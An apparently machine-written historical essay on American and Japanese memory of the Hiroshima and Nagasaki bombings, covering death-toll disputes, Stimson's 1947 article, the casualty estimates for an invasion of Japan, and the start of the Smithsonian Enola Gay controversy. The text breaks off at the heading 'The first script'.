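# How the United States and Japan remember the atomic bombings, and what each memory teaches

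## The bombings of 1945 and how nations remember them

The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on August 6, 1945, and another on Nagasaki three days later. Japan announced its surrender on August 15, which ended the Second World War. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since. Americans and Japanese agree on these facts but remember the bombings differently. In the dominant American account, the bombs ended the war and saved people who would have died in an invasion of Japan. In the dominant Japanese account, Japan was a victim of the bombs and, because of them, has a message of peace for all humanity.

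### The last summer of the war

By the summer of 1945 Japan had lost the war but had not surrendered. Its navy could barely fight, an American blockade was cutting off supplies to the home islands, and B-29 bombers flying from the Mariana Islands had burned large parts of its cities. The historian J. Samuel Walker, who wrote a book on President Harry Truman's use of the bomb, said in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *J. Samuel Walker's Interview* that photographs of Tokyo after the March 1945 firebombing look like photographs of Hiroshima.

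Japan's leaders knew how bad their situation was, but they disagreed about the terms of surrender. Some would have surrendered if Emperor Hirohito could keep his throne. The militants wanted three further conditions: no occupation of most of the country, disarmament by the Japanese themselves, and war crimes trials under Japanese control. They expected an American invasion and hoped to kill so many invaders that Washington would accept milder terms.

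The American plan to invade Japan, Operation Downfall, called for landings on the southern island of Kyushu in November 1945 and near Tokyo in 1946. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005), a collection of declassified documents, describes the White House meeting of June 18, 1945, at which Truman reviewed the Kyushu landing and heard a range of casualty estimates. Casualties include the wounded and missing as well as the dead. Historians have argued about those estimates ever since.

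Meanwhile the Soviet Union was preparing to attack Japan. Stalin had promised his allies that he would join the war about three months after Germany's defeat, which came in May. Japan's foreign minister, Shigenori Togo, did not know this and spent July trying to persuade Moscow to mediate a peace. American codebreakers read his cables. On July 16 American scientists successfully tested the first atomic bomb in New Mexico, and on July 25 the army ordered the use of such bombs on Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata or Nagasaki. The order also authorized the use of further bombs as soon as they were ready.

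On July 26 the United States, Britain and China demanded in the Potsdam Declaration that Japan's armed forces surrender unconditionally, and threatened "prompt and utter destruction" if they did not. An earlier draft included a promise that the emperor could stay, but Truman and his secretary of state, James Byrnes, left it out. Japan's prime minister told journalists that his government would ignore the declaration.

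At 8:15 on the morning of August 6, the B-29 *Enola Gay* dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima with the force of about 15,000 tons of high explosive. Togo urged the cabinet to surrender, but the army first wanted to find out what had happened to the city. On August 8 the Soviet Union declared war, and on the 9th its troops invaded Manchuria, in northeastern China, which Japan had held since the early 1930s. At 11:02 that morning, a second B-29 dropped a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki. Its crew had meant to bomb Kokura but found it overcast. According to Nagasaki's official account, *At 11:02 a.m. August 9, 1945*, they had fuel for only one run over Nagasaki and aimed through a chance gap in the clouds. With his government divided, Hirohito chose surrender at a conference that night and again on August 14. Japan formally surrendered on September 2.

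### Counting the dead

Nobody knows how many people the two bombs killed. The Radiation Effects Research Foundation studies the long-term health of the survivors. Its *Frequently Asked Questions about the Atomic-bomb Survivor Research Program* gives estimates of 90,000 to 166,000 deaths in Hiroshima and 60,000 to 80,000 in Nagasaki within two to four months of the bombings, or 150,000 to 246,000 in total.

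Most writers use one of two totals for the number killed. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2020), in *How many people died at Hiroshima and Nagasaki?*, traced both to their origins. The low total, about 110,000 (70,000 in Hiroshima and 40,000 in Nagasaki), comes from American government and military estimates of the 1940s. The high total, about 210,000 (140,000 and 70,000), comes from a 1977 estimate by Japanese and foreign scientists, who included people missed in the first count, such as commuters and Korean forced laborers. Wellerstein found serious work behind both totals and no defensible reason to average them.

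Much of the gap comes from uncertainty about how many people were in the cities. The City of Hiroshima estimates that about 350,000 people were there, including soldiers, people from nearby towns who had come to demolish buildings, and conscripted laborers from Japan's colonies. The bomb burned military records and killed entire families, leaving nobody to report their deaths. According to the Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Why don't we know the exact death toll from the bombing?*, the city estimated in 1953 that more than 200,000 people had died by 1950. It assumed a population of 420,000, subtracted the 158,000 people it knew to be alive five years after the bombing, and made some adjustments. If it had started from 350,000, the subtraction would have given 70,000 fewer deaths. As of March 2019, the city had confirmed only 89,025 victims by name, as Miyano reported in *23 days until Hiroshima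 Summit* (2023).

The death toll also depends on the cut-off date, because people kept dying of injuries and radiation sickness for months. Later cancers add less than one might expect. RERF estimates that radiation had caused roughly 1,900 cancers among survivors by 2000.

Wellerstein noticed that low death tolls tend to appear in works that stress the need for the bombs, and high ones in works about the suffering of the victims. Two recent articles fit this pattern. The Washington Examiner's *US decision to use nuclear weapons ended World War II* (2025), a defense of the bombing, gives 70,000 dead in Hiroshima and 40,000 in Nagasaki. ABC News' *Hiroshima marks 81st atomic bomb anniversary* (2026), a report on the city's annual ceremony, gives 140,000 and 70,000.

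### What historians dispute

Historians disagree about why the United States used the bombs and about why Japan surrendered. These are separate questions, so someone can believe that Truman wanted to avoid an invasion and also that the Soviet attack ended the war.

Henry Stimson, Truman's secretary of war, published the traditional view of Truman's motives in 1947. In this view, Truman wanted to end the war quickly, Japan would not surrender on acceptable terms without either the bomb or an invasion, and the bomb would cost fewer lives. This is the core of the saved-lives argument, the claim that the atomic bombs prevented more deaths than they caused, chiefly by making an invasion unnecessary. Revisionist historians reply that Japan was already looking for a way out of the war and that American officials knew it. The best known of them, Gar Alperovitz, argued in 1965 that Truman used the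 bomb mainly to impress the Soviet Union. Evidence for his view includes Stimson's diary, in which Stimson called the bomb a "master card" in diplomacy, and Byrnes's expectation that it would help him in negotiations with Moscow. In 1975, Martin Sherwin and Barton Bernstein took a position between these, concluding that American leaders used the bomb primarily to end the war and that leverage over Moscow was, in Bernstein's phrase, "a bonus." Bernstein, unlike Sherwin, also argued that Truman hardly made a decision at all, because he inherited the assumption that the United States would use the bomb once it had one and saw no reason to question it. Bernstein's reading fits the documents better than either the traditional or the revisionist view. As Wellerstein points out in *The Decision to Use the Bomb* (2013), there is no evidence from the time that anyone gave Truman one expected toll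 with the bomb and another without it.

The traditional view of the surrender takes Hirohito at his word, since he referred to the bomb when he announced the surrender to his people. Sadao Asada stresses the shock that the bombs caused in Tokyo, and Richard Frank calls the Soviet attack "significant but not decisive." Revisionists regard the emperor's words as a face-saving excuse. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa, who has worked closely with Japanese sources, also thinks that the Soviet invasion changed the direction of Japanese diplomacy, which the two bombs could not do. The invasion certainly ended Togo's hopes of mediation. Walker thinks that both shocks mattered a great deal and that nobody can separate them. That seems right, since the invasion of Manchuria, the bombing of Nagasaki and the emperor's first decision all fell within about a day.

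Whether the bombs saved lives on balance depends on what would have happened without them. In 1961 Herbert Feis accepted an official American survey's finding that Japan would have surrendered before the end of 1945 even without the bomb, a Soviet attack or an invasion. Bernstein later examined alternatives such as demonstrating the bomb, making a promise about the emperor and simply waiting for the Soviets. He doubted that even a combination of them would certainly have ended the war before November 1, the date of the planned Kyushu landing. These judgments shift as new sources appear. In 1990 Walker, in *The Decision to Use the Bomb*, reported a consensus that the United States had not needed the bomb to avoid an invasion and end the war fairly soon. More Japanese documents became available after Hirohito's death, and by the time Walker surveyed the field again, a middle ground had formed.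 The Wilson Quarterly's *Hiroshima at 60* (2005) summarizes it as the view that Japan's leaders had not been ready to surrender when the first bomb fell.

### National memory and frames

National memory is the account of a past event that a country's officials, schools, museums and media repeat. It differs from what historians find and from what individuals recall. Historians can leave a question open for sixty years, but people who write textbooks, design monuments and give anniversary speeches usually need an answer, and over time a country tends to settle on one. That answer may not match what most citizens think. The Pew Research Center's *80 years later, Americans have mixed views* (2025) found Americans split almost evenly on whether the bombings were justified.

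Paul Fussell's case shows how personal recollection can differ from history. Fussell, later a professor of English, was a combat soldier in 1945. He recalled that when he and his comrades learned that they would not have to invade Japan, they "cried with relief and joy." Nobody can dispute that memory, but in 1981 Fussell used it to defend the bombing itself, and Sherwin objected that Fussell had attributed his own reasons for celebrating to Truman. The survivors of the atomic bombings, known in Japan as hibakusha, have very different memories. Fewer of them are left each year. ABC News put their number at 91,105 in August 2026, with an average age above 86, and the youngest were too small in 1945 to remember the attack clearly. Schools and museums will soon have to teach people about the bombings without them.

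Any such account leaves things out. In the nineteenth century, the French scholar Ernest Renan went further, arguing that a nation depends on forgetting, and even on getting its history wrong, so progress in historical research can endanger it. The United States might prefer to forget that Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the Navy, wanted to warn Japan before using the bomb, since this is hard to reconcile with the story that there was no other choice. Japan might prefer to forget its invasion of China, which is missing from a story that begins on the morning of August 6. Censorship under the American occupation also contributed to forgetting in Japan by delaying public knowledge of what the bombs had done to people.

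A frame is a way of telling an event that settles five questions:

- Whose deaths count?
- When does the story start?
- Who acted?
- What would otherwise have happened?
- What follows from it?

An American might expand the sentence "An atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima" like this: "After nearly four years of war, an American crew destroyed Hiroshima with a single bomb, and Japan surrendered before our soldiers had to invade." Someone in Hiroshima might say instead: "At 8:15 on a summer morning an atomic bomb exploded over our city, and by the end of the year about 140,000 people were dead." Both statements are true. The American starts with Pearl Harbor, is thinking of the soldiers' lives, says who dropped the bomb, and assumes the alternative was an invasion. The natural lesson is that a terrible weapon can be the lesser evil. The Hiroshima speaker starts at 8:15, speaks of the city's dead,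 and doesn't say who dropped the bomb. Because this speaker mentions no alternative, the listener imagines an ordinary Monday, which easily leads to the lesson that nobody should ever use such a weapon again.

Real texts differ in much the same way. The Truman Library Institute's *WWII 80* (2025) describes "an American B-29 bomber" opening its bay doors over Hiroshima and calls the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki a weapon that "helped end World War II." Hiroshima Prefecture's *The Atomic Bombing & Reconstruction of Hiroshima* states that "an atomic bomb was dropped" at 8:15 and that Japan is the only country that has suffered a nuclear attack in wartime.

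A different answer to just one of the five questions can change the lesson. If Hasegawa is right about the Soviet invasion, Japan might have surrendered within weeks without the bombs. The American could then keep every fact about the crew and the city, but could no longer say that the bomb had spared the soldiers from invading Japan. The second version changes most if it starts in 1937, with Japan's full-scale invasion of China. The people who died in Hiroshima are still victims, but it becomes much harder to call Japan a victim.

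## Henry Stimson's 1947 article and the claim of a million lives saved

The argument that the bombings saved lives depends on an estimate of how many people would have died in an invasion that never took place. Defenders of the bombings often put the number at half a million or a million American lives. Henry Stimson did more than anyone else to make the argument familiar, in his article for *Harper's Magazine* in February 1947. But he wrote of a million casualties, not a million deaths, and most casualties survive.

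### Why Stimson wrote it

On August 31, 1946, the *New Yorker* gave all its feature space to John Hersey's "Hiroshima," which follows six survivors through the bombing and its aftermath. Americans had seen little of this before, because their government had withheld almost all the photographs, film and eyewitness accounts of what the bombs had done to people. Reviewers praised the article, national radio carried a reading of the full text, and the book version became a bestseller. Norman Cousins, the editor of the *Saturday Review*, then called the bombings a "crime" and asked why American leaders had ignored scientists who wanted to demonstrate the bomb before using it on people.

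This alarmed James Conant, the president of Harvard, who had sat on the committee that recommended using the bomb. Greg Mitchell's *A Magazine Story Opened Eyes to Hiroshima's Horror* (Mother Jones, 2020) describes the letter Conant wrote to Harvey Bundy, Stimson's wartime assistant. Conant feared that "a small minority" would hand down a "distortion of history" to later generations. He wanted someone of Stimson's standing to reply in a popular magazine. He suggested the reply say that the atomic scientists had not protested (some had), that a demonstration had not been realistic, and that talk of Japan's readiness to surrender was hindsight.

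Conant was also thinking about the Soviet Union. After the article appeared, he told Stimson that Moscow would accept American proposals on atomic energy if it believed that the United States had plenty of bombs and would use them without hesitation in another war. Growing criticism of the bombing of Hiroshima would have made it harder to believe that the United States would use them again.

Stimson, who was 79, had help writing the article. Bundy's son McGeorge did much of the drafting, using rough drafts by his father, by General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, and by two others. Conant then edited the article. He wanted to remove the officials' discussions about letting Japan keep its emperor, and he wrote a passage arguing against a demonstration of the bomb. Truman separately urged Stimson to "straighten out the record." Stimson still worried that friends who thought him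 a kindly Christian gentleman would now find him "cold blooded and cruel."

Stimson was trying to shape national memory, and he sensibly addressed the readers he most needed to persuade. In a letter to Truman, quoted in Sherwin's *Hiroshima as Politics and History* (1995), he explained that the article was partly for "educators and historians," because they would teach the next generation.

### What the article contained and what it left out

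In *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*, Stimson (1947) presented his case as a record of what he and his colleagues had thought at the time, with long extracts from his papers. Japan was losing, he wrote, but it still had about five million men under arms and gave no sign that it would accept unconditional surrender. American forces planned to tighten the blockade and step up the bombing before the Operation Downfall landings, and they did not expect the major fighting to end before late 1946. To avoid this prolonged fighting, Stimson wanted to give the emperor and his advisers a "tremendous shock." He wrote that a demonstration might fail and that the United States had few bombs to spare. After Japan's prime minister rejected the Potsdam Declaration, Stimson considered the bomb a suitable weapon for delivering the shock.

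Stimson wrote that he had been informed, without saying by whom, that an invasion "might be expected to cost over a million casualties, to American forces alone." Later in the article he added that Japan's unbeaten armies could "cost us a million more," on top of the 300,000 battle casualties that Americans had already suffered against Japan. In another passage he wrote that the shock of the bomb would save many times as many lives as it took, both American and Japanese. He gave a number for casualties but none for lives saved, and readers could easily combine the two claims.

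Stimson openly acknowledged that the decision to use the bombs had killed more than a hundred thousand Japanese. He called the bombing "deliberate, premeditated destruction" and defended it as "our least abhorrent choice." He ended by saying that there must never be another war, a lesson the mayor of Hiroshima could have endorsed.

The omissions matter more. Stimson never mentioned the Soviet attack on Japan, so readers could not judge from his article whether it had helped to end the war. Sherwin points out that Stimson also left out his hopes, recorded in his diary, of using the bomb as leverage over Moscow, as well as the intercepted Japanese messages. Stimson did report that Japan had approached Moscow about a negotiated peace, but he dismissed the proposals as vague and did not reveal how he knew of them. Frost (2006) notes in *Teaching Mr. Stimson* that the article never mentions that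 the bombs were radioactive, an omission Frost's students often take a long time to find.

Conant got only part of what he wanted on the emperor. Stimson printed his memorandum of July 2, 1945, which advised telling the Japanese that they might keep their dynasty, and he acknowledged that the Potsdam Declaration had not mentioned the emperor. He did not explain why Truman had dropped the idea or consider whether such an assurance might have brought an earlier surrender. According to Mitchell, Stimson later admitted that possibility in his memoirs. The article devoted one sentence to Ralph Bard's dissent over using the bomb without warning.

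Most of these omissions make the bomb and an invasion seem like the only ways to end the war. The article leaves out the Soviet attack and includes little discussion of the surrender terms. *Four Days in May*, a study of Stimson's part in the decision, notes that he and other defenders of the bombing insisted after the war that these had been the only two choices, although this was far from certain in the spring of 1945.

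The article was a great success. *Harper's* let any newspaper reprint it free, and the *Washington Post* ran the whole text. The *New York Times*, which had praised Hersey, now found Stimson's reasoning "irrefutable." A history republished by the U.S. Army (1957) still described the article as the first authoritative explanation of the decision.

### How casualties became lives

In the estimates military planners made in June 1945, about one casualty in five was a death. At that rate, Stimson's million casualties would include about 200,000 deaths, far fewer than a million but roughly as many as the two bombs caused.

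The first reports of Stimson's article kept his word "casualties," and Time's *Least Abhorrent Choice* quoted the sentence containing it. Truman was less careful about the difference between casualties and deaths. In January 1953 he wrote to James Cate, a professor working on a history of the air war. In that letter, *Truman's Reflections on the Atomic Bombings* (Truman, 1953), he recalled asking General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, at Potsdam what the toll of an invasion would be "in lives." He wrote that Marshall estimated at least a quarter of a million "casualties" and perhaps a million. Historians have found no record of that meeting. Truman's handwritten draft gave only the quarter of a million, and an aide added the million to match Stimson's article, so the letter does not independently confirm Stimson's figure.

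Two years later, Truman wrote in his memoirs that Marshall had told him an invasion might cost half a million American lives. The letter to Cate does not support this. A writer for Mises Wire, a libertarian opinion site, applied the usual ratio of casualties to deaths in the Pacific and got between 50,000 and 250,000 dead.

Large estimates of the lives saved were already circulating when Stimson published his more cautious figure, so the number did not simply grow with each retelling. The New Atlantis' *Why Were They Dropped?* reports that soon after Nagasaki, Winston Churchill credited the bombs with saving at least 1,200,000 Allied lives, a million of them American. Groves thought this somewhat high and put the total at just under a million. Stimson added the authority of a former secretary of war who had seen the plans.

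| Speaker and date | Number | Deaths or casualties? | Whose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truman, radio address, August 1945 | "thousands and thousands" | Deaths | Young Americans |
| Churchill, August 1945 | At least 1,200,000 | Deaths | Allied, including a million Americans |
| Truman, speech to the Gridiron Club, December 1945 | 250,000 | Deaths, by implication | Young American men |
| Stimson, *Harper's*, February 1947 | Over 1,000,000 | Casualties | American forces |
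| Truman, letter to Cate, January 1953 | 250,000 to 1,000,000 | Casualties | Americans, with "an equal number of the enemy" |
| Truman, memoirs, 1955 | 500,000 | Deaths | Americans |
| President George H. W. Bush, December 1991 | "millions" | Deaths | Americans |

Bush's figure is higher than any 1945 estimate discussed below. All the lives counted in the table are American, except for Churchill's Allied troops and the "equal number of the enemy" in the letter to Cate. Later defenders of the bombing paid more attention to the Japanese who would have died in an invasion, whom Stimson had mentioned only in passing.

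Critics of the article have misremembered it in the same way as admirers and politicians. Sherwin and Mitchell both set out to correct Stimson, but Sherwin wrote that Stimson and Truman had both published a figure of 500,000 killed, and Mitchell wrote that Stimson had estimated a million American lives saved. Neither number of deaths is in the article.

### What people estimated in 1945

The highest estimate to reach Truman came from former president Herbert Hoover, whom he asked for advice in May 1945. Hoover sent him several papers, and in one of them, "Memorandum on Ending the Japanese War," he warned that an invasion might kill between 500,000 and a million Americans. The Wilson Quarterly's *Hiroshima Revisited* points out that this many deaths implied two to five million casualties. Hoover did not show how he had arrived at his figure, but a former archivist at the Hoover library thinks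 it probably came from briefings by Pentagon intelligence officers.

D. M. Giangreco, a military historian, traced what happened to the memorandum in History News Network's *President Truman and the Atom Bomb Decision*. Truman wrote "From Herbert Hoover" across the top and sent it to Fred Vinson, who was in charge of war mobilization. He then had copies made for Stimson, Acting Secretary of State Joseph Grew and Cordell Hull, Grew's former chief, and asked them for written comments. Vinson, Grew and Hull did not object to the number, but the army's staff, in a paper for Stimson, called a million dead "entirely too high under the present plan of campaign."

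The prediction later used to justify the bomb first appeared in Hoover's memorandum, which argued for negotiating with Japan and offering it milder terms. Hull therefore attacked the memorandum as an "appeasement proposal."

The planners responsible for the invasion had much lower figures. On June 15 the Joint War Plans Committee's *Details of the Campaign Against Japan* (1945) estimated American casualties for three versions of the campaign. If the landing in southern Kyushu led to an invasion of the Tokyo area, as planned, the committee expected 193,500 casualties, including 40,000 killed. If Japan surrendered after fighting confined to Kyushu, it expected 132,500, including 25,000 killed. If American troops had to fight in both southern and northwestern Kyushu and then around Tokyo, it expected 220,000, including 46,000 killed.

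The committee based its loss estimates on earlier battles in the Pacific, but it had limited confidence in this method and called its figures an "educated guess." Landings there had ranged from the slaughter on Tarawa atoll to an unopposed landing at Lingayen in the Philippines, and the planners could not tell which kind of fighting to expect on Kyushu.

Truman probably never saw these estimates. Douglas MacEachin, a former head of analysis at the CIA, writes in the agency's *The Final Months of the War With Japan* that the Joint Planning Staff, which handled the paper next, deleted the whole table of casualty estimates without replacing it. An army general then added figures from earlier battles. Meanwhile Marshall had asked General Douglas MacArthur, who would command the Kyushu landing, for his own projection. MacArthur's staff expected 105,050 battle casualties in the first ninety days.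 Marshall asked again, stressing how much casualties worried the president, and MacArthur replied that actual losses would be much lower but gave no new number. Many readers have taken Marshall's second cable as a hint that the first answer was unwelcome.

*Minutes of Meeting Held at the White House* (McFarland, 1945) records the discussion on June 18. Marshall told Truman that experience in the Pacific varied too much for him to estimate casualties in numbers, but he said that those in the first thirty days on Kyushu should not exceed those on the Philippine island of Luzon, where Americans had suffered 31,000. Admiral Ernest King expected losses between those on Luzon and those on Okinawa.

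Admiral William Leahy, Truman's chief of staff, thought the comparison with Luzon was too hopeful. He said that troops on Okinawa had suffered 35 percent casualties and that applying this percentage to the Kyushu force would give a good estimate. When he asked how large that force was, Marshall answered 766,700. The minutes do not show anyone calculating the result, which is about 268,000 casualties. But many of the 766,700 would have been support troops, and Leahy noted in his diary that Marshall expected no more than 63,000 casualties among 190,000 combat troops. Leahy's percentage gives about 66,500 casualties if applied only to those combat troops, roughly a quarter of the figure for the whole force.

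Truman approved the Kyushu landing and left the decision about Tokyo for later. He said he had hoped to avoid "an Okinawa from one end of Japan to the other." The minutes contain no casualty estimate for the entire campaign.

A month later William Shockley, a physicist advising the War Department, produced the most alarming casualty estimates of the war. JF Ptak Science Books (2009), a bookseller's site, reproduces the passage from Giangreco's work. Shockley wondered whether nations always fight on as stubbornly as their soldiers do. If they did, he reasoned, Japan would give up only after losing a larger share of its people than Germany had, and Americans would have to kill five to ten million Japanese. The United States might suffer between 1.7 and 4 million casualties, including 400,000 to 800,000 killed. His memorandum of July 21 proposed further study, and he had not yet confirmed the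 pattern on which the calculation depended. It went to Edward Bowles, an adviser to Stimson, after Stimson had left for Potsdam. There is no sign that it reached Truman before Hiroshima.

The planners' estimate looks like the best of these, since they had a definite plan and showed their reasoning. But one of their main assumptions, that Japan would have about 350,000 military personnel on Kyushu by November, was already wrong by August. According to MacEachin's study of intercepted messages, American intelligence put the number at 534,000 and rising on August 2. MacArthur's intelligence chief wrote that the reinforcements were changing the situation "sharply." Raising the planners' estimate of 40,000 deaths in proportion gives about 61,000, though this is a crude adjustment. The real increase might have been larger, because attackers lose more of their advantage as the defenders' numbers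 approach their own. Even so, deaths would have reached half a million only in a very different kind of war.

### Was the figure a postwar myth?

Historians began to attack the half-million figure in earnest in the 1980s. Rufus Miles, a former government official, called it a "strange myth" in the journal *International Security* in 1985. He thought it likely that Japan would have surrendered before any invasion, and concluded that the bombs had almost certainly prevented no more than 20,000 American deaths, and perhaps none. Barton Bernstein, who called the half-million claim "a post-war creation," followed in 1986 with an article based on the planners' paper of June 15. Inkstick's *What Oppenheimer Misses About the Decision to Drop the Bomb* summarizes his argument that the planners had warned that nobody could estimate the losses accurately, and that their numbers were far below those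 Truman later gave.

Bernstein kept at the subject for years and returned to it at length in *Reconsidering Truman's Claim of 'Half a Million American Lives'* (Bernstein, 1999). He cared about more than accuracy, complaining in a letter to a physics magazine that the claim had "blocked many from pondering the alternatives" (Bernstein, 1990). Someone who believes the choice was between Hiroshima and half a million dead Americans has little reason to ask about the emperor or the Soviet Union.

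Bernstein had argued that there was no proof Truman ever saw Hoover's memorandum. Giangreco found the president's handwriting on it and the replies Truman had requested, which led to the meeting of June 18. He also argued that the casualty tables at that meeting understated the losses on Okinawa by leaving out men who had collapsed from exhaustion or combat stress. Counting these men, he put American ground casualties there at 65,000 or more, compared with 34,000 in Marshall's table.

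People in Washington did talk about half a million deaths before Hiroshima, and Truman took the possibility seriously enough to ask his advisers about it, so the number was not invented after the war. But Giangreco makes too much of the advisers' silence, since Hull was angry about Hoover's peace terms and Grew was a diplomat. The army's staff, whose job was to make such estimates, rejected the figure. Giangreco stresses that the staff referred only to "the present plan of campaign," which he fairly takes to suggest that they could imagine a longer war with more deaths. That does not make Hoover's warning the military's forecast, and it does not provide a source for Stimson's million casualties or for the conversation with Marshall that Truman remembered.

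Political sympathies affect the whole debate. *Casualty Estimates for the Invasion of Japan*, a study of what Truman's cabinet knew, notes that revisionists and opponents of nuclear weapons tend to favor the low estimates, while military historians and veterans tend to favor the high ones. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Invasion That Didn't Happen* accuses left-wing academics of distorting the subject. It also argues that wartime estimates usually assumed too few Japanese defenders, which is correct at least for Kyushu. The dispute over casualty estimates helped wreck the Smithsonian's *Enola Gay* exhibit in 1995.

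Robert Newman and Richard Frank have made a more important objection to Miles and Bernstein, that their counts leave out people under Japanese occupation. In 1945 Japan still occupied much of China and Southeast Asia, where people were dying of hunger, disease, forced labor and massacre. In *Truman and the Hiroshima Cult* (1995), Newman estimated that each additional month of war would have killed more than 250,000 people, most of them Asians. Frank took up the estimate in *Downfall* (1999) and argued that no moral judgment about the end of the war can ignore these deaths. Both Americans who defend the bombing by pointing to American soldiers and critics who reply that few of those soldiers would have died overlook them.

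Newman's figure is rough because it is an average over a long and chaotic war, and because deaths from famine and disease continue after a surrender. It could be far too high and still change the argument, as a simple calculation shows.

### A worked example

To say how many lives the bombs saved, one has to compare what happened with a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if something had been done differently. The sum looks like this:

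Lives saved = (chance of an invasion × deaths in the invasion) + (extra months of war × deaths per month elsewhere) − deaths from the bombs

This estimate uses the planners' figure of 40,000 American deaths in an invasion and bases Japanese deaths on the losses at Okinawa. *Learning from Truman's Decision*, which argues that a quick end to the war also saved many Japanese, gives those losses as about 12,500 Americans, 110,000 Japanese soldiers and 75,000 civilians, or about fifteen Japanese for every American. At that ratio, an invasion that killed 40,000 Americans would also kill about 600,000 Japanese, for a total of 640,000 deaths. The estimate uses Newman's figure of 250,000 a month for deaths elsewhere, and 200,000 for deaths from the two bombs, which is near the middle of RERF's range. The remaining assumptions are the chance of an invasion and how much longer the war would have lasted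 after August 15.

| What would have happened without the bombs | Chance of invasion | Extra months of war | Lives saved, counting everyone | Lives saved, counting only Americans in the invasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan surrenders at the end of August, after the Soviet attack | 0 | 0.5 | −75,000 | 0 |
| An early surrender is likely, but the war could drag on | 1 in 4 | 3 on average | 710,000 | 10,000 |
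| Japan fights until mid-June 1946 | Certain | 10 | 2,940,000 | 40,000 |

The middle row adds 160,000 for the risk of an invasion to 750,000 for three months of war elsewhere, then subtracts 200,000. In the top row the answer is negative, which means the bombs killed more people than they saved. The facts about 1945 are the same in every row, and the answers differ because each row makes a different assumption about what Japan's leaders would have done next.

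The American total also depends on how many Americans would have died in an invasion. Replacing the planners' figure of 40,000 with Hoover's low estimate of 500,000 raises the American total in the middle row from 10,000 to 125,000. Reaching Truman's half million requires both accepting Hoover's figure and assuming that the invasion was certain.

When everyone's deaths are counted, the length of the war matters most. Even without an invasion, at Newman's death rate, the bombs would have saved more people than they killed if they shortened the war by more than 24 days. If the true rate was half his estimate, they would have had to shorten it by more than 48 days. The strongest case that the bombs saved lives therefore does not depend on Operation Downfall, the planned invasion, although nearly every American version of the argument is about it.

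### Would Japan have surrendered anyway?

Suppose someone found a reliable estimate from July 1945 of how many Americans would die in an invasion. It would be evidence about Truman's motives, because it would show what he had reason to fear, but we would still need to know how likely the invasion was to judge whether the bombs were necessary.

The planners wrote that they could not estimate the losses from blockade and bombing alone because they could not predict when Japan would surrender. Truman had approved only the Kyushu landing, which was still twelve weeks away when the first bomb fell. An essay in The New York Review of Books stresses that the much larger invasion, to which the high casualty figures apply, was not due until the spring of 1946. That left time for other events that might lead Japan to surrender. In the paper that Marshall read aloud on June 18, the chiefs of staff suggested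 that a Soviet attack might be "the decisive action" that pushed Japan into surrender, either at once or soon after an American landing.

Higher expected casualties might also have made an invasion less likely. Frank argues that the Japanese buildup on Kyushu was undermining support for the landing, especially in the navy, and that Truman might never have let it go ahead. If so, it is a mistake to use the high casualty estimates that the buildup would justify while treating the invasion as certain. In a 1985 letter to the *Los Angeles Times*, printed as *Myth of Lives Saved by A-Bombs*, a reader noted that Bernstein had reduced the number of American lives saved to perhaps 20,000, but thought it more important that an invasion had not been the only alternative.

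The most influential claim of this kind is the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's official finding, which Feis accepted in 1961, that Japan would have surrendered early. The Survey had been studying the air war against Germany, and on the day Japan announced its surrender, Truman asked it to study the air war against Japan as well. Its *Summary Report (Pacific War)* (1946) concluded that even without the atomic bombs, Japan would certainly have surrendered by the end of 1945, and in all probability before November 1. Stimson cited another of the Survey's reports, *Japan's Struggle to End the War*, as evidence that the bomb had been the "controlling factor" in the surrender, but he did not mention that this report also concluded that Japan would have surrendered by then without the bomb.

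Critics of the bombing have relied on the Survey ever since, but its evidence is weak. Its staff interviewed Japan's surviving leaders and claimed that their testimony supported its conclusion that Japan would have surrendered early. Newman reread the interviews and found that much of the testimony was evidence against that conclusion. Prince Fumimaro Konoe, a former prime minister who had wanted peace, told the Americans that without the bomb the war would probably have lasted all year. The historian Gian Gentile has argued that the Survey's conclusions also reflected its interest in showing what conventional bombing could do. Paul Nitze, who led much of the work in Japan, had expected an early surrender before the interviews began. Bernstein, a critic of the half-million claim, also found the Survey's conclusion unreliable when he examined it in 1995. The Survey may still have been right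 about November, but it had not shown this, and "certainly" was far too strong.

People who quote the Survey also tend to overlook what would have happened in those extra weeks. Its prediction assumed that the blockade and the bombing would continue. According to the planners' paper of June 15, American aircraft would drop more bombs on Japan before the Tokyo landing than the Allies had dropped on Germany in the whole war. People in occupied Asia would have gone on dying as well. If Japan had surrendered on November 1, two and a half months later than it did, about 625,000 more people would have died outside Japan at Newman's rate, three times as many as the atomic bombs killed. So the bombs could have saved lives even if the Survey was right that they were not needed to prevent an invasion.

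## The Smithsonian's Enola Gay exhibit, 1993 to 1995

For almost fifty years Americans argued about the atomic bombings mainly in print. In the early 1990s the National Air and Space Museum in Washington planned an exhibit that would present the argument next to the Enola Gay, the aircraft that dropped the Hiroshima bomb. The museum belongs to the Smithsonian Institution, which runs the country's national museums and gets most of its money from Congress. The museum planned to open the exhibit in May 1995, in time for the fiftieth anniversary of the end of the war. The Smithsonian cancelled it in January 1995, after a year of rewriting had satisfied neither the veterans nor the historians.

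### The plane and the museum

The Smithsonian had owned the *Enola Gay* since 1949. From 1953 to 1960 the plane stood outdoors at an air base, where weather, animals and souvenir hunters damaged it, according to WETA's *How to Exhibit the Enola Gay Was a Decades-Long Struggle* (2025). Staff then took it apart and stored it. Veterans who had flown in B-29s lobbied for its restoration, and work began in December 1984. The bomber, with a wingspan of 141 feet, was too big for the museum, so the curators planned to show only the front of the fuselage.

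Martin Harwit, an astronomer from Cornell University, became the museum's director in 1987. He had escaped from Czechoslovakia as a boy, and many of his relatives died in concentration camps. As a soldier in the 1950s, he worked on nuclear weapons tests in the Pacific. He said that anyone who had seen a hydrogen bomb explode at fairly close range would never want to see one used on people. Harwit thought the museum should cover what aircraft had done in war as well as how they flew. His critics could point to the law governing the museum, which required it to "memorialize" American aviation but also called for "educational material" on its history.

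In July 1993 Tom Crouch, who headed the museum's aeronautics department, asked Harwit whether he wanted an exhibit to make veterans feel good or one to make visitors think about the consequences of the bombing. "Frankly, I don't think we can do both," he wrote.

### The first script

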